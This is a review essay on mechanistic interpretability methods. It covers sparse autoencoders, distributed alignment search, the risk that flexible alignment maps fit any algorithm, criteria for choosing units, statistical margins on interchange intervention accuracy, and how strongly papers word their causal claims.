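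Their other main example bears more directly on the question of units. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". Sparse features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had picked its rhyme before starting the second line, and further interventions confirmed it. A supervised search could have tested for this only if someone had thought to look for a planned word at the line break.

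Peng and colleagues also explain why imperfect features matter less when a researcher only wants a hypothesis. If a feature misses a third of the texts that contain a concept, any detector built on it misses them too. But a researcher with a hypothesis can name the concept, relabel the data and check the prediction without using the feature again.

I find this convincing as an account of where SAEs are useful, but it holds them to a lower standard. The headline experiment shows that the features are good summaries of text, but doesn't test whether a network computes with them. Only the interventions in the couplet and addition examples provide evidence on that. It is also unclear whether SAEs are the best source of ideas. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter thought it still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than other techniques, including ones that don't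 require large resources up front. Marks noted that semantic search was a good baseline in a game where teams investigate a model's hidden flaws. Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for noticing accidental formatting differences in their data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, but thought they could plausibly have found these without SAEs.

### Using both

Many of the better SAE results already combine the two approaches. Researchers train the dictionary on unlabelled text, then use labels or interventions to choose features from it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also uses a probe. The features with the highest statistical scores for a concept were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resemble the probe's often steered about as well, probably because the SAE had split one concept among several entries, so including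 them helps.

The opposite order also works. Wu and colleagues took the names of about 16,000 SAE features and trained a supervised direction for each on texts written by a language model. The SAE supplied only the list of concepts, and a method with a better training objective found the directions. Each generated text cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost under a cent. Researchers can add a new concept without retraining the rest. Cheap labels weaken one of the main arguments for unsupervised methods, although someone still has to supply the list of concepts.

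A language model can also help with the list, as it did when it named the headline features. For a claim about a network's internals, it would have to propose a variable, write pairs of prompts that change only that variable, and predict the output after each swap. Researchers could then use DAS or ordinary patching to test the proposal on prompts the language model hadn't seen when it proposed the variable. Automating the proposals would make it practical to try hundreds of variables instead of three or four. It would also make it easier to find one that fits by luck, so the final test needs data that wasn't used to choose the variable.

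## If a flexible map can fit any algorithm, what does a good fit show?

A hypothesis can also fit for the wrong reason if the alignment map, the invertible function that gives a layer new coordinates, is too flexible. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, so it can miss nonlinear codes such as the onion code. Nonlinear maps can capture such codes, but Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow every invertible map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Researchers could then learn nothing about how the network works from a perfect score.

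The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps can miss variables a network uses, while unrestricted maps can find variables it doesn't use. Researchers have no accepted principle for choosing how much flexibility to allow between these extremes.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
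- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely meets the second condition, if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. Other networks can violate it, because some nonlinear functions give the same output for different inputs. But in the network for the equality task, no two of 1.28 million random inputs gave the same activation. The third condition can fail in language models whose last layer is too narrow to make every token the top choice, but this seems rare in practice. The conditions therefore cover most networks that anyone would want to explain.

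### How a map can fake a carry

To see how the proof works in the addition example, suppose the map gives a layer two new coordinates and sets both to a label that identifies the whole input. The activation for 17+25 becomes (0.1725, 0.1725), and the activation for 30+47 becomes (0.3047, 0.3047). Because the first coordinate now identifies both addends, it determines the carry, the tens digit, the answer and every other variable that depends on the input.

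Replacing the first coordinate of 17+25 with its value from 30+47 gives (0.3047, 0.1725). No input has this pair of labels, so the map can turn the pair back into any activation that it hasn't already used. If the researcher thinks the coordinate holds the carry, the map can return an activation that makes later layers output 32. The map can instead make them output 72 if the researcher thinks it holds the tens digit, or 77 if the researcher thinks it holds the whole answer. These hypotheses contradict one another, but each has a map that gives it an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

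The map must be invertible, so it can't return the same activation twice. An unused activation is always available, because a tiny change to an activation usually doesn't change the output. Each output therefore has a continuous region of activations, which contains more points than any list of swaps could need. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to preserve the label.

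In effect, the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, which they tested separately.

### Fitting networks that can't do the task

They used a reversible network for their nonlinear maps. Each layer splits a vector in two and adds a learned function of one half to the other, so subtracting that function's output undoes the step. Adding layers makes the map more flexible.

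They first returned to the equality network, where DAS had found both equalities in layer 1 but not in layer 3. A ten-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, so the variables no longer seemed to have a particular location. On a randomly initialised network, the most flexible map still reached over 80% IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The exception was the algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object, which stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This is probably because the map was too small, not because the result is a counterexample to the theorem. With 1,000 training pairs, the map scored over 99% on those same pairs, but with 1.28 million it never passed 55%. The trained network also makes the objects hard to tell apart. In layer 1, the closest inputs that share both equality values are about 20 times nearer to each other than the closest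 inputs that don't, compared with about 2 times in the raw inputs.

The second experiment used indirect object identification (IOI) and four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the first or second name appears again. Only the two larger models learned the task. With swaps in the middle layer, nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, but less accurately.

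The map can get a perfect IIA score for a task that the network can't do, even though the theorem requires a network that solves the task. This is possible because IIA counts the runs with swaps. A swap produces a new combination of coordinates, which the map can turn into an activation that gives the right answer. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its usual wrong answer.

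### Simpler maps work as training proceeds

Sutter and colleagues repeated the IOI search at different stages of the 410M model's training. The model begins to succeed at the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | When it fits the algorithm almost perfectly |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, eight layers | At every stage, including before training |
| Nonlinear, four layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
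| Nonlinear, one or two layers | Later in training |
| Linear | Only in the fully trained model |

The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that training gradually arranges the information about the two names so that a simple map can recover it. If so, how simple a map can be and still fit is better evidence about a network than any single map's score. Sutter and colleagues tend to see the result as support for linear representations, but admit they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

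### The nonlinear entries in the 2025 competition

The same question arises for the best scores in the BlackboxNLP competition, where one team entered two nonlinear versions of DAS. The first adds a small MLP to the step that mixes features:

h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

Here x is the feature vector, W_u and W_d are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are nonlinear functions. The second version keeps only the tanh. The table shows the IIA that Arad and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent and averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

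| Variable | DAS | DAS with MLP | DAS with tanh only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 83 (89) | 84 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (78) | 70 (79) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the right answer | 77 (91) | 81 (94) | Not entered |
| Carry | 54 (65) | Not entered | 53 (65) |

Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method could itself learn a variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

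Three details make that less likely here. The team used the MLP only during training, so the final map may be much less flexible than a reversible network. The version with an MLP scores almost the same on the city attributes as the less flexible version with only a tanh. A method that could invent variables should also have improved the score on the carry, but the one version tested on it didn't. This evidence is indirect, and running both methods on a Llama model with random weights would be a more direct test.

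### Which maps should researchers allow?

The simplest policy is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to expect a linear code. However, it rules out the variables that motivated nonlinear maps, and it doesn't prevent every false match, as *Parasite Features* showed. The risk grew with more expressive maps. In one task, such a map could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps on hard tasks when simple ones fail. It also points out that a false match doesn't prove the variable is absent, since the model might store it nonlinearly.

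Another policy is to limit how complex the map can be, a choice that researchers who train probes have also faced. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts adapted Hewitt and Liang's random-label control for probes to causal methods in 2024. Other probing researchers reported accuracy at several levels of complexity, or measured how much description a probe needs. The field never agreed on one solution, but researchers would learn much more from a curve of IIA against complexity, with a second curve for a randomly initialised network, than from one score.

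Testing on new inputs seems the most promising option. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues then used the 410M model to train maps on one set of names and test them on another. Even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised version of the model, while on the trained version the nonlinear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map fitted fairly well. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar contrast with price ranges, where a rotation fitted to an untrained model failed every transfer test.

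This is good evidence that the trained model contains something the random one lacks, but it comes from one task and one model. It also depended on holding out the right inputs, because new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. A researcher who doesn't know what a map might have memorised can't be sure which inputs to hold out.

### Does a network implement every algorithm?

Philosophers have debated an older form of this problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked loose definitions of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any matching between the system's states and a program's states is enough, almost any system carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts with the right causal relations. The theorem raises a stronger version of the problem, because the faked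 variables also pass causal tests.

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by distinguishing implementation from explanation. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if it can be rewritten in new variables without losing information, and those variables can then be grouped into the algorithm's variables. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which rewritings are permitted. Each rewriting also determines which operations on the original system count as setting one of the new variables.

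Their example uses the shapes task, where the algorithm checks whether each pair of shapes matches, giving P and Q, and then compares P with Q. A different circuit computes the final answer R directly from all four shapes. It also computes P, but no later step uses it. Q is true exactly when P equals R, so one can rewrite this circuit in terms of P and Q, and by this definition it implements the algorithm.

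Comparing the operations shows how strained the match is. Setting P to "match" changes one value in the algorithm, but the corresponding operation in the circuit also replaces the way R is computed, so that R depends only on the second pair. Setting P alone would not affect the circuit's output. Allowing only operations that set existing values would exclude this match, but it would also exclude many reasonable ones.

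Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. Someone who could perform the required operations would have complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms, and could set any one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others. But they deny that every such match explains much. Researchers usually want an explanation to cover behaviour they haven't observed, such as answers to new inputs or the effects of further training.

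For example, suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm supports this kind of prediction only if the network feeds new inputs into the same variables. A map that has memorised a set of names gives no reason to expect that. The three philosophers cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unusual versions of a task, such as price questions in Turkish lira.

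On one account, a part of a network represents something only if it carries the relevant information, the network uses that information, and the part can get it wrong. The last condition complicates the use of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as a match. An algorithm with this mistake built in fits the network perfectly, while the ordinary algorithm fits slightly worse. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, a researcher has to prefer the ordinary algorithm, so the algorithm with the highest IIA isn't always the best explanation.

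This account doesn't settle which maps to allow, and its authors expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks. But it replaces an argument about definitions with a test. Researchers can use the proposed algorithm to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and treat the match as explanatory only if the predictions are correct.

### Several explanations without exotic maps

Even with ordinary units, more than one explanation can fit a network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. The relation between circuits and algorithms is also many-to-many, so starting from a circuit doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

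Duplicated parts alone can give a network many circuits that produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network solves a task in three steps and has two interchangeable units for each step. Keeping one unit per step preserves the behaviour, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smallest circuits. If a circuit may also keep both units at a step, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 circuits in total.

A single circuit can also be interpreted in several ways. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when two bits differ. One neuron is active only for (1, 0), another only for (0, 1), and the network outputs 1 if either is active. The two neurons are never active together on real inputs, so "at least one is active" and "exactly one is active" describe the last step equally well. Copying the first neuron's value from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) makes both active, and the network still outputs 1, which favours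 "at least one is active". But the network never reaches that state without the intervention, so the distinction may not matter to how it does the task.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the choice between readings. They ask whether two models share an algorithm, without first identifying it. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they create variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then record the share p of comparisons in which a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Their score is

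congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the models share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

They first tested this on 600 small transformers that detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

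On IOI, earlier researchers had found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and medium and a different one shared by Pythia models of several sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were unexpectedly similar to some GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that shares its algorithm.

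To create variants of a pretrained model, researchers still need to know which parts lie outside its circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit also affects the variants. The method then compares models by measuring how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into the other's. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this may work poorly when activations lie on complicated curved surfaces. A more flexible comparison would again raise the question of how much flexibility to allow.

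## By what criteria should a unit be judged?

Several explanations can fit the same network, so a good fit isn't enough to decide which unit to use. In their survey of mediators, Mueller and colleagues propose judging a unit by its sparsity, generality, selectivity and faithfulness. For some purposes, they also propose considering how easily people can understand it.

| Criterion | A unit does well if | Typical measure |
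|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | it is a small part of the network | Number of parts or dimensions needed to keep the behaviour |
| Generality | it works on a wide range of inputs | Score on kinds of input that the search didn't use |
| Selectivity | it affects the behaviour in question and little else | Change in other behaviours when the unit changes |
| Faithfulness | an explanation built on it matches what the network does | Behaviour that remains when everything else is replaced, or interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) |
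| Understandability | people can tell what it stands for | None that is reliable |

Researchers routinely report faithfulness and increasingly report sparsity, and benchmark scores such as CPR and CMD combine the two. They report generality less often because testing it requires writing inputs that differ in kind from those used in the search. They seldom measure selectivity separately. Many assume that a small, faithful unit will also be selective, but Mueller and colleagues want more evidence for this.

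The neurons in a small, faithful circuit, such as the one Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, may have other functions on other text, so assuming they have only one is risky. Understandability is the hardest criterion to measure. People usually find sparse features easier to read than neurons, but automatic readability scores don't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

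### Three goals, three sets of weights

How much each criterion matters depends on what the researcher wants to do with the unit.

| | Explaining a behaviour | Testing a hypothesis | Finding where to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, generality, selectivity | Important | Important | Important, ideally as part of the tests of the edit |
| Faithfulness | The unit preserves the behaviour | Changing the unit changes the output as predicted | Not assessed separately |
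| Understandability | Important | Less important | Less important |
| Performance after the edit | Not relevant | Not relevant | Comes first |

A unit needn't be interpretable by itself when a researcher is testing a hypothesis, because the hypothesis already gives it a meaning. Someone editing a model mainly wants the edited model to behave correctly. Retraining every weight might make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it might also move other landmarks, or the edit might fail when someone rephrases the question. Mueller and colleagues therefore prefer the sparser and more general kind of unit when two kinds work about equally well.

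### Where does a model hold a city's country?

A good unit for a city's country would let a researcher change the country a model assigns to the city without changing the continent or language it assigns, as in the RAVEL benchmark.

The next table rates four candidate units. M marks ratings based on measurement, and A marks ratings based on argument, including arguments from a model's architecture. The sizes are for GPT-2 small.

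| | Full layer | Attention head | Learned subspace | Set of sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Poor: 768 numbers (A) | Fair: 64 numbers (A) | Good: the researcher can limit its size (A) | Good if a few features are enough (A) |
| Generality | Good: it carries what the model knows about any city (A) | Fair (A) | Poor for the city's language (M) | Doubtful: features can be very narrow (A) |
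| Selectivity | Poor for the city's continent (M) | Poor: most heads carry several things (A) | Best of those tested (M) | Well below a learned subspace (M) |
| Faithfulness | Exact if the swap covers every position (A) | Uncertain: other heads may compensate (A) | Weak: IIA of 58%, when a useless unit scores about 50% (M) | Inexact: features miss part of the activation (A) |
| Understandability | Poor (A) | Poor (A) | Comes from the hypothesis (A) | Good if the labels are right (A) |

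Only five of the twenty ratings are based on measurements. Two of those concern a different attribute, and the five come from three different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The selectivity ratings for subspaces and sparse features come from Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They looked for a place in the network where distributed alignment search (DAS) clearly beat neurons, so its advantage over neurons is partly a result of where they looked. Their comparison of sparse features with neurons doesn't have this problem.

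Another drawback of attention heads is that finding one may show how information moves through the model without showing where the model holds it. For example, a head might carry "France" to the end of the sentence only when the prompt asks for a country, while the model may hold that information far from the route the head reveals.

Mueller and colleagues think full layers may be enough for editing. They recommend learned subspaces mainly for testing hypotheses, and single directions, such as sparse features, as a starting point for explaining behaviour. This advice is sensible in general, but when the information sought is a city's country, even the learned subspace scores barely above a useless unit, so none of the four kinds of unit works well there yet.

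### Perfectly faithful and uninformative

The criteria can conflict. A whole network is perfectly faithful to itself and covers every input, but calling it the mediator explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore ask for the fewest *non-trivial* causes.

The same problem can occur with a small unit. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They then used DAS to test seven hypotheses at every layer. Each hypothesis had one inner variable, which was a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the total.

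The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but this doesn't show that the model has added anything by the early layers, because swapping a subspace that carries all three numbers always produces the source's answer. Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers had its own subspace, and by layer 11 only the total fitted. Between those layers, the other hypotheses fitted only partly. X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 can look back at X but not ahead to Z when it processes Y.

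A score of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is mostly right or that it is thoroughly misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs, so they let the hypothesis vary with the input. Their combined model assigns each input either an informative hypothesis or the trivial one, which specifies only that the answer is the total. They call the share of inputs with an informative hypothesis the model's strength. A greedy search then increases strength as far as it can while keeping IIA above a chosen level.

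Combining hypotheses helped most when the required accuracy was high. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, single hypotheses covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs when the required interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the requirement was lowered to 80%, single hypotheses already covered all 64.

This shows the trade-off between strength and faithfulness, but a list of inputs explains little unless the inputs have something in common, which the greedy search doesn't require.

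### On which inputs does a hypothesis hold?

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for what the inputs share. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, and link two of them if swapping the unit's value between them in either direction gives the predicted output. They search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, then train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to the group. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* used an early version of this idea that required every pair in the group to succeed, so a single failed swap could exclude an input.

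In the main example, GPT-2 small learns to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two input tokens. A subspace in layer 7 matched the final answer with an IIA of about 78%, but it carried only C. The table shows why such a subspace can still appear to carry the answer.

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Predicted output | Output if the unit holds only C | Agreement |
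|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | The source's C | The source's C | Always |
| True | True | True | True | Always |
| False | True | True | The source's C | When C is true |
| True | False | The source's C | True | When C is true |

If A, B and C are each true half the time, a unit that holds only C agrees with the prediction on about 81% of random pairs, close to the measured score. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "A and B" is true, so the researcher can tell which variable is missing. When Li and colleagues added that variable and repeated the procedure, they found a separate signal for A. They also found that the model computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

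They then turned to a task that other researchers had already studied. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Overall, only 24% of input pairs had a link. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for those in the middle. A classifier given only the position picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse features reached 98%. Sparse features can thus help mark where a hypothesis applies, even if they aren't the units it describes.

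The result for cities is less encouraging. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues trained a subspace to change a city's language and leave its other attributes alone. Its IIA on new examples was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% when both cities in a swap were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Those swaps should leave the language unchanged, so a subspace with no influence would also pass. The second row of the logic table has the same weakness, since no swap there could have changed the output. A group of inputs is evidence for a hypothesis only if the variable differs within the group.

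### How many swaps are enough?

IIA is an estimate from a sample of swaps, but papers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies one. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, the true score lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 100 swaps give a margin of about 14 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes 738 swaps.

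Researchers usually look at early results, run more tests where something seems wrong, and stop when the score looks convincing, which the formula doesn't allow for. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test, with a chance below δ that *any* of these intervals misses the true score.

A simple version divides the allowed chance of error among all possible stopping points. A more efficient version simulates a gambler betting against each candidate value for the true score, and rejects a value once the gambler's money has grown 20-fold (for 95% confidence). The betting version needs far fewer tests when the results vary little.

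On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average. After 2,000 runs, the margin was 7 points with the simple method and 0.5 with betting. A three-head circuit recovered 96.4%, so on this measure ten more heads added only 0.8 percentage points.

A guarantee also applies only to the interventions the researcher sampled. Asiaee shrank one layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and swapped random subsets of the remaining units between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the smaller network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At 50%, it agreed only 68.9% of the time. Calling the smaller network "99% faithful" without stating the swap probability would therefore be misleading.

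Searching many places also raises the chance that the best result is due to luck. When someone tests 26 layers and reports the best one, a standard correction is to divide the allowed error rate by 26.

All of this depends on the score measuring the right thing. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests which measures can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, using a benchmark of ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. The systems include a simulated gas, a predator-prey model, a transformer compiled from a sorting program, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, the researchers also made invalid explanations by changing the system, its description or the map between them.

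One study compared more than thirty measures. In six smaller experiments, each designed around a subtle error, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the error in only two. One reason is that IIA checks only the output, so an inner variable can behave wrongly without affecting the score. The study's own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six errors. It changes one or more high-level variables, makes a matching change in the detailed system and compares the results. It also adds noise to the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and counts any effect on the output as an error. Versions without this noise missed two of the six.

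About 30 interventions were enough in most systems, but rare errors take more tests to find. If an explanation fails on 2% of inputs, it takes about 150 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

CAE is harder to use on a language model than IIA because a researcher has to produce activations that stand for any chosen value of a variable, while an interchange intervention copies them from another input. CAE also takes the map between the two levels as given, so it can't rule out a map flexible enough to fit anything. The idea of disturbing what an explanation leaves out is easier to adopt, and tests of circuits already do something similar.

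### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues follow Pearl in sorting claims into three levels, which they illustrate with refusals. At the first level, association, a claim might be that certain activations predict refusals. At the second, intervention, it might be that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. At the third, counterfactual, a claim concerns a single case, for example that a particular change would have produced a refusal on a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

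In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 claims used wording that could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers report finding "the circuit" with a patching experiment, which suggests that no other circuit would suffice. Excluding wording that may just be customary lowered the figure to 47%.

Even that range is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation with human oversight, and rerunning it with a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. Joshi and colleagues also classify "encodes" inconsistently, as counterfactual language in the study but as a claim of association in the same paper's checklist. They stress that the study is about wording and doesn't show that the papers' findings are unreliable.

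*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. One such assumption for activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. One for DAS is that the optimiser has found a real match and not a spurious one. Obtaining a high IIA doesn't test either assumption.

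In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them at all. Five presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so partly. The papers were not a random sample, and one person coded all of them.

A follow-up in which two coders checked 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders read only abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found one. The main audit can also be harsh. It lists no test in the IOI paper that could count against that paper's assumptions, although Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test.

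Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list the assumptions in a numbered section. Under their proposal, authors should also test each main assumption or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. The checklist by Joshi and colleagues adds the exact quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out and the inputs to which the claim applies.

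A researcher following these rules would replace "layer 10 stores the country" with the share of prompts on which swapping a particular subspace at the city's name changed the model's answer for the country, and the share on which its answer for the continent stayed the same. The researcher would also name the model and the kinds of city tested, and state whether anyone had checked for a dormant pathway.
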